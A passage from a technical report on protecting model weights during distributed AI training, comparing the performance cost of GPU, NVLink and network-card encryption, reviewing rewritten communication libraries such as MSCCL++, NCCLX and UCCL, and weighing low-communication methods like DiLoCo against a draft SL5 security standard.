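A second experiment supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues increased the bucket size from 44 MB to about 430 MB, which cut the number of all-reduces per step from about 145 to nine. Each transfer carried almost ten times as much data but took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt and authenticate, and the total time for cryptography fell by 90%. Buckets of 861 MB saved only one more all-reduce and took longer overall, because the authentication work exceeded the GPU's capacity for parallel processing.

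With the best bucket size, encrypted training of GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took 1.62 times as long as unencrypted training, and on four GPUs it took 3.03 times as long. These figures don't quite fit the others in the paper. Lee and colleagues report that larger buckets made the four-GPU run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the original 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold. The remaining slowdown on four GPUs is therefore somewhere between three and six times.

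Even these numbers probably overstate the slowdown of a real training run. GPU memory limited the GPT-2 models to one text sequence per GPU at a time, which made the computation in each step very short. The size of the gradients doesn't depend on the number of sequences, so if each GPU had processed eight sequences per step, the same encryption work would have made a step about six times as long instead of 42 times.

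The software was also slow. Without encryption, a step took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds on two GPUs, depending on the model, and about 1.2 times as long on four. GPT-2 XL's encrypted steps on four GPUs therefore took roughly 10 to 40 seconds. In each step, each GPU encrypted and decrypted about 19 GB, at a rate of 0.5 to 2 GB/s, which is less than the 4 GB/s that NVIDIA gives for encryption on the processor. Larger buckets would raise the rate to perhaps 5 to 20 GB/s, still less than half that of a single 400 Gb/s link.

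Lee and colleagues checked their software against a real H100 in confidential mode. Its step times were within 16% of the H100's for the ResNet models and differed by 1.3% on average for the language models. But they could run this check on only one GPU, so it involved no gradient exchange between GPUs. The check confirms their model of the link between processor and GPU but provides little evidence about encryption between GPUs, which causes nearly all of the slowdown.

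Training took 1.81 times as long with a tree all-reduce as with the ring, because a GPU in the middle of the tree has to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the result for a third while the rest wait. With FSDP on two GPUs, where each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, encryption lengthened GPT-2 XL's step by only 21%. How a model is split across GPUs can therefore affect the overhead more than the choice of cipher.

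### The bandwidth budget between machines

All of these tests ran inside one machine. Larger jobs also send gradients through NICs, where the CPU may have to do the cryptography. A machine with eight GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) NICs can send 400 GB/s and receive 400 GB/s at the same time. At 4 GB/s, the CPU could encrypt only 1% of that outgoing traffic. Lee and colleagues' own OpenSSL-based code reached only 1.82 GB/s.

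More processor cores help if the 4 GB/s is the speed of a single core, as seems likely. But if the network uses different keys from the GPUs, the processor has to handle each byte several times:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data for its host.
2. The sending host decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network.
3. The receiving host decrypts it and encrypts it again for its GPU.
4. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

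Each host then does two operations on every byte it sends and two on every byte it receives, which means processing 1,600 GB/s at full load. At 4 GB/s per core, this would occupy 400 cores even if the work divided perfectly. The virtual machine in NVIDIA's test of confidential inference had 256 virtual processors. If a host has too few cores and encrypts at 4 GB/s per GPU, communication takes 12.5 times as long, and a step that spends 20% of its time on exposed communication takes 3.3 times as long.

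NVIDIA's confidential mode currently pushes operators towards this slow route. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in that mode, so the NIC can't read GPU memory directly. Data instead passes through bounce buffers, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as stretches of main memory outside the virtual machine's protection that hold only encrypted data. The GPU and the virtual machine each copy data in and out, encrypting and decrypting as they go. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it encrypts faster on recent processors, but the speedup can't close a hundredfold gap.

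Hardware support for a protocol called TDISP can remove the bounce buffers. TDISP lets a protected virtual machine accept a device into its trusted area, and circuits at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic. The processor and the GPU must both support it, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. A NIC accepted this way could read plaintext from the GPU at full speed, but its firmware would be in the trusted code base.

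The alternative is to give the two GPUs a shared key. The hosts would then only relay ciphertext and the processor would do no cryptography, so a NIC could read the encrypted buffers directly without being trusted. Each GPU would have to encrypt at 50 GB/s to keep up with a 400 Gb/s link, and at up to 0.45 TB/s for the network bandwidth NVIDIA lists for Rubin. Software like Lee and colleagues' is far too slow for that, so this approach probably needs encryption circuits on the GPU's path to the network.

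### Encryption built into NVLink

NVIDIA has built encryption circuits for NVLink. On the earlier H100 and H200, an operator who wants several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine uses Protected PCIe mode, which covers eight GPUs and four NVLink switches. NVIDIA says this mode leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. Anyone who can tap the NVLink connections or compromise a switch can therefore read the gradients, although the operator can verify the switches' configuration at start-up.

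Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at or near the speed of the link, according to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Software support came later. The release notes for NVIDIA's 580 driver cover only a single Blackwell GPU per virtual machine, but a user in the forum thread confirmed that encryption worked across eight B200 GPUs with the 590 driver. NVIDIA now supports encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300.

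NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter language model on a B300 system with confidential mode on and off. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 400 GB and has to be spread over several GPUs, so the test probably included NVLink traffic. Across seven load levels and two prompt lengths, confidential mode lowered throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. This result is a much better guide to current hardware than the 41.6-fold slowdown in software, but it leaves three gaps.

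First, NVIDIA tested inference. It attributes the slowdown mainly to the extra work of launching each GPU program securely and to slower transfers between CPU and GPU, and notes that small units of work slow down the most. Training usually launches larger units, so it could slow down less, but it also moves far more data between GPUs. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for training.

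The test also left symmetric memory, a faster method of communication, switched off in the baseline. A customer who normally uses it could therefore see a larger loss from confidential mode. NVIDIA measured confidential mode as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from encrypting NVLink.

Encryption is also spreading beyond eight GPUs and beyond NVIDIA. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin extends encryption to a whole rack. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) introduces a security module from the chip-design company Synopsys for UALink, a newer protocol for connecting accelerators within a rack. Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* describes a similar circuit that encrypts and authenticates requests and responses with AES-GCM at up to 800 Gb/s. Both documents are suppliers' specifications for parts of future chips, and neither includes a measurement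 on a working cluster.

### Encryption in the network card

The most developed way to encrypt traffic between machines is in the NIC. This protects data on the cables and, with some methods, in the switches. But the NIC receives plaintext, and anything that can read the PCIe link or the GPU buffers that the NIC reads can see it too, so the host and the NIC's firmware stay in the trusted code base.

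*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2020) presents a protocol for authenticating and encrypting RDMA traffic. A program installs a secret key on each queue pair and chooses whether the NIC should authenticate only the headers, authenticate the whole packet, or also encrypt the contents. In a workshop talk on the design, Taranov (2021) explained that encrypting in the program is not enough, because the NIC carries out an RDMA write without involving the receiving processor. An attacker can therefore record a valid encrypted write and resend it later, and the NIC will put the old data back in memory.

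RDMA's own sequence numbers can't prevent this because they have only 24 bits. A fast card sending 200 million packets a second goes through every number in about 80 milliseconds. In sRDMA, both ends count with 64 bits but send only the last 24, and the receiver can work out the rest because packets arrive in order. The protocol adds 16 bytes to each packet, or 0.4% of a 4,096-byte packet, compared with 32 bytes for IPsec. Unlike IPsec, it also works on native InfiniBand.

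Giving each queue pair its own key would also block the local attack in *NeVerMore*, which IPsec did not stop. The attacking process would need the victim's key to forge packets that pass the check. To save NIC memory, sRDMA can also derive all the keys in a protection domain from one master key. Taranov and colleagues implemented the protocol on a programmable network card, using eight ARM cores to process the packets. The prototype's speed is therefore a poor guide to that of a NIC with sRDMA built into its circuits, which no vendor seems to sell.

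Operators can already buy NICs that encrypt traffic with IPsec. *Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022) tested IPsec on two BlueField-2 cards with a 100 Gb/s link. The cards' circuits encrypted RoCE traffic at nearly 86 Gb/s, slightly below their unencrypted speed. Communication would take at most 16% longer, even if the unencrypted link had reached its full 100 Gb/s. At that limit, a training step that spends 20% of its time on exposed communication would take about 3% longer, and one that spends 55% would take about 9% longer.

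The same cards reached less than 5 Gb/s when they applied IPsec to ordinary network traffic, because that traffic went through the card's software. When Diamond moved the encryption to the card's own processor cores, throughput was just under 10 Gb/s without authentication. Traffic therefore benefits from a card's encryption circuits only if it takes the path that uses them. An operator who sends storage or start-up traffic through the same card should measure it separately.

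To confirm that IPsec was working, Diamond also put an older BlueField card between the two machines to inspect the packets. The card forwarded unencrypted RoCE traffic at up to 70 Gb/s and dropped almost no packets. Anyone can buy such a card, so an attacker with access to a cable could realistically intercept traffic in an unencrypted training cluster.

MACsec, a third method, encrypts Ethernet traffic on each link separately. In the IOWN Global Forum's *Sensor Data Aggregation and Ingestion PoC Phase 2* (2026), a team that included NVIDIA sent video frames over RoCE to a GPU, with ConnectX-7 cards doing the encryption. MACsec added no measurable latency, processor load or power consumption. But the system handled at most 125 compressed video streams, or 140 with a newer way of driving the cards. At an assumed 300 kB per frame, 125 streams would need only about 5 Gb/s of a 100 Gb/s link.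 The test shows that MACsec works with GPUDirect RDMA, but not whether it keeps up with a saturated link.

The methods differ mainly in who can still read the data:

| Method | Where the data is encrypted | Who handles plaintext on the way | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | On each cable | NICs and every switch | No loss in a lightly loaded video test |
| IPsec | From NIC to NIC | NICs | Nearly 86 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s link |
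| sRDMA | From queue pair to queue pair, in the NIC | NICs | Prototype on a card's processor cores |
| Encryption in the GPU | From GPU to GPU | Nobody | Steps 1.2 to 82 times as long in software; 1.0–7.5% lower inference throughput with Blackwell's confidential mode |

The Ultra Ethernet specification, an industry design for AI and supercomputer networks, includes encryption and authentication between endpoints in its transport protocol, so RoCE's successors would not need a separate layer such as IPsec. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these features affect the performance of a training job.

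### Why switches can't add encrypted gradients

Every method that keeps plaintext away from the switches also prevents them from adding gradients. A switch that receives two AES-GCM messages can't produce the encrypted sum, because adding the ciphertexts gives a meaningless result and the tags no longer match. MACsec avoids this problem only because each switch decrypts the data.

Some forms of encryption allow a switch to add encrypted values without decrypting them. Suppose three GPUs hold the gradients 11, 22 and 33 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. They add the secret masks 40, 75 and 90 and send 51, 97 and 23. The switch adds these and gets 71, but the masked values reveal nothing about the gradients. The receivers subtract the sum of the masks, 5, and get the correct total, 66.

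This scheme is hard to use for training. Gradients are floating-point numbers, so the GPUs would first have to convert them to integers, which loses precision or takes more bits. The receivers need the sum of all the senders' masks for every gradient, which takes a lot of extra computation unless the masks are designed to cancel. The most serious problem is that a compromised switch can add any number to the total. An ordinary authentication tag can't detect this because no sender computed a tag for the sum.

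Losing in-switch reduction between machines often changes nothing, because NCCL leaves CollNet off by default. The loss can matter more inside a machine, where NCCL uses CUDA's multicast functions to set up reductions in the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's operations guide lists these functions as unsupported for a single confidential GPU and in Protected PCIe mode.

### What the SL5 draft requires of GPU links

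The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires both link encryption and end-to-end encryption for accelerators in a Weight Enclave. To defend against someone tapping the connection, the accelerators must encrypt in hardware all data that crosses chip-to-chip links such as NVLink and UALink. To defend against the host, data must arrive at the accelerator already encrypted by its source, and the accelerator must encrypt it again before it reaches anything the host can read.

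The accelerator must cut off the host's access to a memory region before decrypting data there, and must finish encrypting the data before restoring access. By this rule, a GPU that sends gradients through a NIC would have to encrypt them itself if the host can read the buffer, so IPsec in the NIC would not be enough.

Current hardware meets some of these requirements:

| Requirement in the draft | NVIDIA Blackwell |
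|---|---|
| Hardware encryption between accelerators | Yes, over NVLink for up to eight GPUs |
| Encryption from the source to the accelerator | Partly: the protected virtual machine handles plaintext and keys |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls | No: it depends on the processor's trusted execution environment |
| Key storage that the host can't read | The fused identity key qualifies; the driver in the virtual machine shares the keys for the processor link |
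| Resistance to physical attack on the chip | NVIDIA's threat model excludes it |

Encrypted NVLink is the requirement closest to being met, and rack-scale encryption would extend it to the group sizes used in large training runs. The other requirements are harder to meet because they involve changes to the chip. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach vendors while new chips are still being designed, because these features take years to develop. They also recommend testing a sample of delivered accelerators to check that the protections work as the vendor describes.

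For links between sites, the draft calls for at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But it confines each Weight Enclave to a single facility and calls for large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted physical media. A training run spread across distant sites would have to exchange gradients infrequently enough to ship them that way.

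Encryption does not prevent one attack that the draft treats as unsolved on commercial hardware. The host could combine individually legitimate operations, such as a copy and an export, into a sequence that takes the weights out of the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising defences. In a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, the firmware checks the whole sequence of tasks, which requires the vendor's cooperation. Alternatively, an operator could compile the workload into a few fused GPU programs and verify that no program or combination of programs can leak data. This needs no new hardware, but the communication code would have to be simple enough to verify.

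## Rewritten communication libraries and what they removed

Communication code has to be small for people to verify it. Nobody seems to have built a small library for large-scale training with security as the aim, but four groups have rewritten parts of the communication stack for speed, and their results show how much of it training can do without. *MSCCL++* (Hwang, Jangda and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's library of that name. Si and colleagues describe NCCLX, which Meta built for its Llama 4 models. *An Extensible Software Transport Layer for GPU Networking* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents UCCL, a network plugin for NCCL. Zero-SM NCCL, by He and colleagues, is a set of changes to NCCL itself.

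| | What it replaced | What stayed underneath | Published size | Best reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCCL++ | NCCL's algorithms and its send and receive operations | A CPU thread, verbs, the kernel drivers, the NIC | No total | Collectives 1.7 times faster on average, up to 5.4 times |
| NCCLX | NCCL's transport, for the operations the user chooses | All of NCCL and everything below it | No total | Training steps up to 12% shorter, start-up up to 11 times faster |
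| UCCL | The NIC's decisions on paths, sending rates and lost packets | NCCL, verbs, the kernel drivers, the NIC | 27,400 lines of C++ | Up to 3.3 times faster than Amazon's transport, about equal to a ConnectX-7 |
| Zero-SM NCCL | GPU programs that copy data and wait for signals | The rest of NCCL, its proxy threads, RDMA | No line count | Training up to 3.5% faster with FSDP, up to 14.9% with pipeline parallelism |

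None of the four removes a kernel driver or any firmware, and NCCL is only about 2% of the code counted earlier. But NCCL has direct access to the weights, so a simpler library would still be worth having.

### A smaller core in MSCCL++

NCCL's send and receive operations need both GPUs to take part, and they copy data through internal buffers. MSCCL++ replaces them with four simpler operations. *Put* writes data directly from one GPU's buffer into another's, *signal* indicates that the data has arrived, *wait* blocks until the signal comes, and *flush* confirms that the sender may reuse its buffer. MSCCL++ also has two operations for NVLink switches, one that adds data from several GPUs and one that broadcasts it. It includes a small Python-based language for writing collectives and a copy of NCCL's interface that lets existing programs switch without changes.

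For transfers between machines, the GPU puts each request in a queue. A CPU thread reads the queue and calls ibv_post_send, the verbs function that hands a request to the NIC. Below that call, the stack is the same as NCCL's.

MSCCL++'s largest speedup over NCCL, 5.4 times, was for small all-gathers on A100 GPUs. For large messages, the speedup was up to 1.8 times on A100s and 2.4 times on H100s. Much of the gain came from algorithms suited to the particular machine, such as one in which every GPU sends to all the others at once. Language model inference, which sends many small messages, ran 1.11 times faster on average in one serving framework and 1.31 times in another. The multi-machine tests of collectives used at most four machines, and Hwang and colleagues leave training for future work. Microsoft runs MSCCL++ in several Azure AI services.

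They also counted the lines each library had to change to support AMD's MI300X, which came to 35,480 for RCCL and 1,307 for MSCCL++. Excluding build files and new algorithms, fewer than 10 of the MSCCL++ lines were specific to AMD. An auditor has to review the library again for each new GPU generation, and that review is much shorter when the design confines hardware details to a thin layer.

Adopting MSCCL++ has so far added code to RCCL, which keeps its older algorithms. Hwang and colleagues report that RCCL now uses MSCCL++ by default on current AMD hardware, while AMD's usage tips describe a narrower role that an operator has to switch on. MSCCL++'s direct writes share the security drawback of NCCL's symmetric memory, because a put over the network requires the program's own buffer to accept remote writes. The signal also requires memory that accepts remote atomic operations.

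### Two transports in one process

Meta built NCCLX from NCCL, whose copying and handshakes it found too slow for a network that spans several buildings. NCCLX therefore adds a second transport, CTran, which lets the NIC read and write program buffers directly. CTran has its own code for NVLink, InfiniBand and RoCE, and sockets, so it covers the same kinds of link as NCCL. Each standard operation runs in either the original NCCL code or CTran, depending on the user's settings, so a process that uses NCCLX loads both.

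Slow start-up helps explain why Meta thought this worthwhile. At 96,000 GPUs, NCCL took more than four minutes to initialise, and hardware faults restart jobs often at that scale. The last process waited about 100 seconds to reach the coordinating process, and the time to work out the topology grew with the square of the number of GPUs. Beyond 64,000 processes, the operating system's queue of incoming connections overflowed and silently dropped some of them. NCCLX finds peers through PyTorch's connection service and uses faster algorithms. At the best reported speedup, these changes would cut the four minutes to a little over 20 seconds.

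Some of Meta's changes probably also reduce exposure, because they leave fewer open queue pairs and registered buffers for an attacker to target. In early Llama 4 experiments, NCCL's buffers used about 10 GB of each GPU's memory because it opened connections for every algorithm in advance. NCCLX opens connections and allocates channels only when an operation needs them. On 64,000 GPUs, this and a more compact way of storing records cut memory use from about 8 GB to 4.2 GB, and the changes kept queue pairs below 2,000 per NIC. NVIDIA has had a similar on-demand feature in NCCL since version 2.22, so operators don't need NCCLX to get it.

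Other additions in NCCLX increase exposure to attack. For tensor parallelism, each process registers a block of memory and gives its address and key to every other process in the group, so one compromised machine receives the keys to every process's block. NCCLX also includes profilers and failure-tracing tools. An operator could delete the original NCCL path and keep only CTran, but Si and colleagues don't describe anyone trying this.

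### Moving decisions out of the NIC

UCCL's purpose seems closer to a security engineer's, because it moves logic out of closed hardware. An RDMA NIC normally controls the sending rate, the choice of network path and the recovery of lost packets. UCCL does this in ordinary C++ on the host's processor, for 32 KB chunks rather than single packets. Where the NIC supports it, UCCL uses a connection type without the NIC's own recovery and congestion control. It spreads traffic over 256 queue pairs, which usually take different paths through the network.

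On two machines with ConnectX-7 cards, UCCL was at most 4% slower than the hardware. On Amazon's network, it was up to 3.3 times faster for all-to-all exchanges and up to 1.37 times faster for all-reduce, and it cut an image model's training time by roughly a tenth. However, on a machine with eight GPUs and eight NICs, UCCL used 32 processor cores for communication instead of 16.

An auditor can read UCCL's transport logic but not a NIC's firmware. The NIC still checks remote keys and reads and writes GPU memory, though, so an operator has to trust its firmware as much as before. UCCL adds 27,400 lines of code, about three quarters the size of NCCL 2.22.3, and NCCL loads them into the training process as a plugin. One mode, for Amazon's NICs, also needs about 170 lines of changes to NCCL.

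The simpler connection type may even make it easier to get a NIC to accept forged packets. A NIC that has to accept new messages after losing an earlier one can't accept only the next expected sequence number, and that number is most of what an attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess. Nobody seems to have tested this on UCCL.

### What a few percent of speed is worth

Zero-SM NCCL leaves the GPU's general-purpose units (SMs) free by using copy engines inside a rack and NCCL's proxy thread between machines. To convert the resulting speed-ups into dollars, He et al. multiplied the number of GPUs by the rental price and the time per step, divided by the tokens per step, and scaled the result to 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Meta's Llama 3. They used a cloud provider's on-demand prices of $10.50 an hour for a GB200 GPU and $8.60 for a B200.

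A speed-up of s saves a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + s) of the cost, which is 3.4% for a 3.5% speed-up and 13% for a 14.9% speed-up. The largest saving they estimated for a single pretraining run was $2.6 million. They caution that this isn't a full cost model, because the tests used only 32 or 64 GPUs and real runs use more, in different layouts. A company that owns its GPUs would also pay less than the on-demand rate. Even so, the measurements took about 2,800 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $30,000 at the same prices.

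The same reasoning applies to the other rewrites. If a run uses $100 million of GPU time, Meta's best result, a 12% shorter step, would save $12 million. By comparison, one person reading 200 lines an hour at an assumed $200 an hour could review all of UCCL for about $27,000. The greater concern is the risk that the new code contains an exploitable flaw, which nobody has quantified. With no such figure and no published vulnerabilities in the library, a manager will nearly always choose the measured saving.

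The same calculation applies to security measures. Giving up 3.5% of speed on the $100 million run costs about $3.5 million and adds about three days to a 90-day run. A developer who expects state attackers could reasonably accept that to keep the older staged path, which is less exposed to attack. A developer racing a competitor may care more about the delay than the expense.

Tests by He and colleagues also show why old code rarely goes away. Zero-SM NCCL can't yet do arithmetic, so it handles all-gather and all-to-all but leaves all-reduce and reduce-scatter to the existing GPU programs. It beat the older ring code by up to 3.5% in FSDP training, but the symmetric-memory code was better when messages were small or the processor was the bottleneck. With pipeline parallelism, the new one-sided transfers helped deep pipelines but slowed a two-stage pipeline by 3.9%. No method was best in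 every case, so a library that serves every customer has to keep them all, along with the code that chooses between them.

The design also doesn't copy data into an intermediate buffer, so it can't encrypt data during that step. Hardware in the copy engines or the links would have to do the encryption.

### A collective for one fixed topology

An operator with one type of machine doesn't need a general-purpose library. Using MSCCL++'s Python language, Hwang and colleagues wrote an all-reduce for eight H100 GPUs on an NVLink switch in 15 lines. It used the switch to reach up to 56% more bandwidth than an equivalent version that didn't. The operator must trust much more than those 15 lines, including the executor, which interprets them on the GPU, and the core operations underneath. Writing the collective directly on the core operations would remove the executor. Versions written this way were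 about 3% faster on average but took weeks to develop instead of days.

Several inference frameworks also include their own all-reduce. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM uses one for small messages and falls back to NCCL for large ones, and vLLM has one that works only within a single machine. These implementations show that short, special-purpose collectives are practical over NVLink, but none replaces the network code.

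The best evidence for traffic between machines comes from NCCLX, where Meta wrote a separate all-reduce to combine gradients between groups of GPUs, so that training can continue when one group fails. It uses a single ring algorithm with a fixed chunk size of 8 MB. It was about as fast as NCCL's all-reduce with half as many thread blocks (groups of GPU threads), and 9–18% faster with the same number. Each group has about 4,000 GPUs, so a run with 100,000 GPUs would have about 25 groups and a short ring.

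A ring alone would be too slow for the longer exchanges inside each group. An all-gather among 1,024 GPUs takes 1,023 steps around a ring, and each step is slow if it crosses buildings. For these exchanges, Meta uses recursive doubling, which doubles the data each GPU holds at every step, so 1,024 GPUs need only 10 steps. A library for one large cluster would therefore probably need two or three algorithms, compared with six in NCCL 2.19. This approach bears most directly on security because it removes code from the process that holds the weights. Nobody has published a complete library of this kind, with start-up and recovery code, running a large training job.

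### Leaving out RDMA or the vendor's driver

NCCL can already run over ordinary TCP sockets, which would let an operator drop the RDMA libraries and drivers and put the traffic back under the kernel's control, but communication would be slower. In one of the few recent measurements, Zhou and colleagues compared NCCL over kernel TCP with a version of UCCL that uses AF_XDP, a Linux feature that passes packets to a program without the kernel's TCP/IP code. On two Amazon virtual machines with 50 Gb/s links and no RDMA, UCCL was up to 4.1 times faster for small messages and 2.3 times for large ones.

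If communication took 2.3 times as long, a training step that spends 20% of its time on exposed communication would take 26% longer, and one that spends 55% would take 72% longer. This probably understates the loss against RDMA, because both versions in the test copied data through main memory and the link was an eighth as fast as the 400 Gb/s links in many clusters. A 26% increase would add $26 million to a $100 million run, about ten times the largest saving that He and colleagues estimated. Plain TCP is therefore realistic for start-up traffic and slow links between sites, but device-memory TCP, which avoids the copies, is a better candidate for the main gradient exchange.

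A more radical option is a small framework that drives the GPU itself. The open-source framework Tinygrad has its own driver for some AMD GPUs, which runs as an ordinary program in place of AMD's kernel driver. This approach could remove a lot of code, because NVIDIA's GPU kernel driver alone is larger than the rest of the communication stack. The GPU still runs the vendor's firmware, however. A program that controls a GPU directly can also make it read or write any main memory the device can reach, so the operator would need a strict IOMMU configuration, which operators often turn off for GPUDirect RDMA. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model across many machines this way, so its drawbacks at scale are unknown.

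### Training that communicates rarely

The remaining route changes the training method so that groups of GPUs need to exchange much less. In DiLoCo, each of M groups, called learners, trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text. The learners then compare how far their weights have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (weights H steps ago − weights now)

An outer optimiser treats this average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, from which all learners continue. The learners exchange data once every H steps, which cuts the total traffic between them by a factor of H. Each exchange is still as large as before, so a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different steps.

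*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes the need for learners to wait for each other. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends back the result. If one learner fails, the others carry on. The paper simulates a cluster in which each chip fails about once a year and measures the share of time spent on useful work:

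| Simulated chips | One learner, restarting on fewer chips after a failure | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 96% |
| 2,400,000 | 40% | 86% |

The researchers used only about a thousand physical chips. If their simulation is right, 16 learners would get about an eighth more useful work from 150,000 chips, far more than the 3.5% gain from Zero-SM NCCL in FSDP training. Developers would then have a commercial reason to split their clusters into weakly connected parts, which security engineers would also want.

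The method may produce a somewhat worse model. *AutoLoCo* (2026) compared ordinary data-parallel training with DiLoCo and with its own version, which adjusts how often the learners synchronise:

| Method | Synchronisations | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Every step | 2.7233 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 2.8020 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 2.7842 |

These gaps matter because loss falls slowly as developers add computing power, so making up the difference by training longer would probably take much more than a few percent extra computing power. The Google team, by contrast, reports that its finished models perform comparably to data-parallel training on tests. It is still unclear which finding holds at the largest scale. *SPICE* (2026), a newer method, exchanges fewer values with more peers to limit the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

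The largest public run of this type described so far is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens, roughly a fourteenth of Llama 3's total. Participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146, to roughly 1 to 2 GB each. The run demonstrates training with low bandwidth but does not show how to keep weights secret, since anyone could join and each participant trained a copy of the model.

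The main security benefit is that ordinary encryption, though slow, becomes practical for the links between learners, which could then use plain TCP instead of RDMA. Encrypting the 200 GB of a 100-billion-parameter model takes 50 seconds at 4 GB/s, the rate NVIDIA gives for encryption on the processor. That is too slow to do at every step, but it can run in the background once every 100 steps if a step takes several seconds.

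Every learner still has a full copy of the model, so an attacker needs to break into only one. The syncer also handles weights in plaintext unless a trusted execution environment protects it. Each learner may contain thousands of GPUs that exchange data at every step, which still requires the whole existing stack.

A learner small enough to fit in one rack would avoid the second problem. A Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs with 288 GB each, or about 20.7 TB, which is roughly enough to train a trillion-parameter model even if training takes ten times the memory of the parameters. All traffic within a step would stay on NVLink, so the operator could leave the RDMA libraries and drivers off these machines unless storage needed them. The GPU driver and the NVLink code would stay. But 16 such learners would use only 1,152 GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400 learners, and nobody seems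 to have shown that training still works well with so many.
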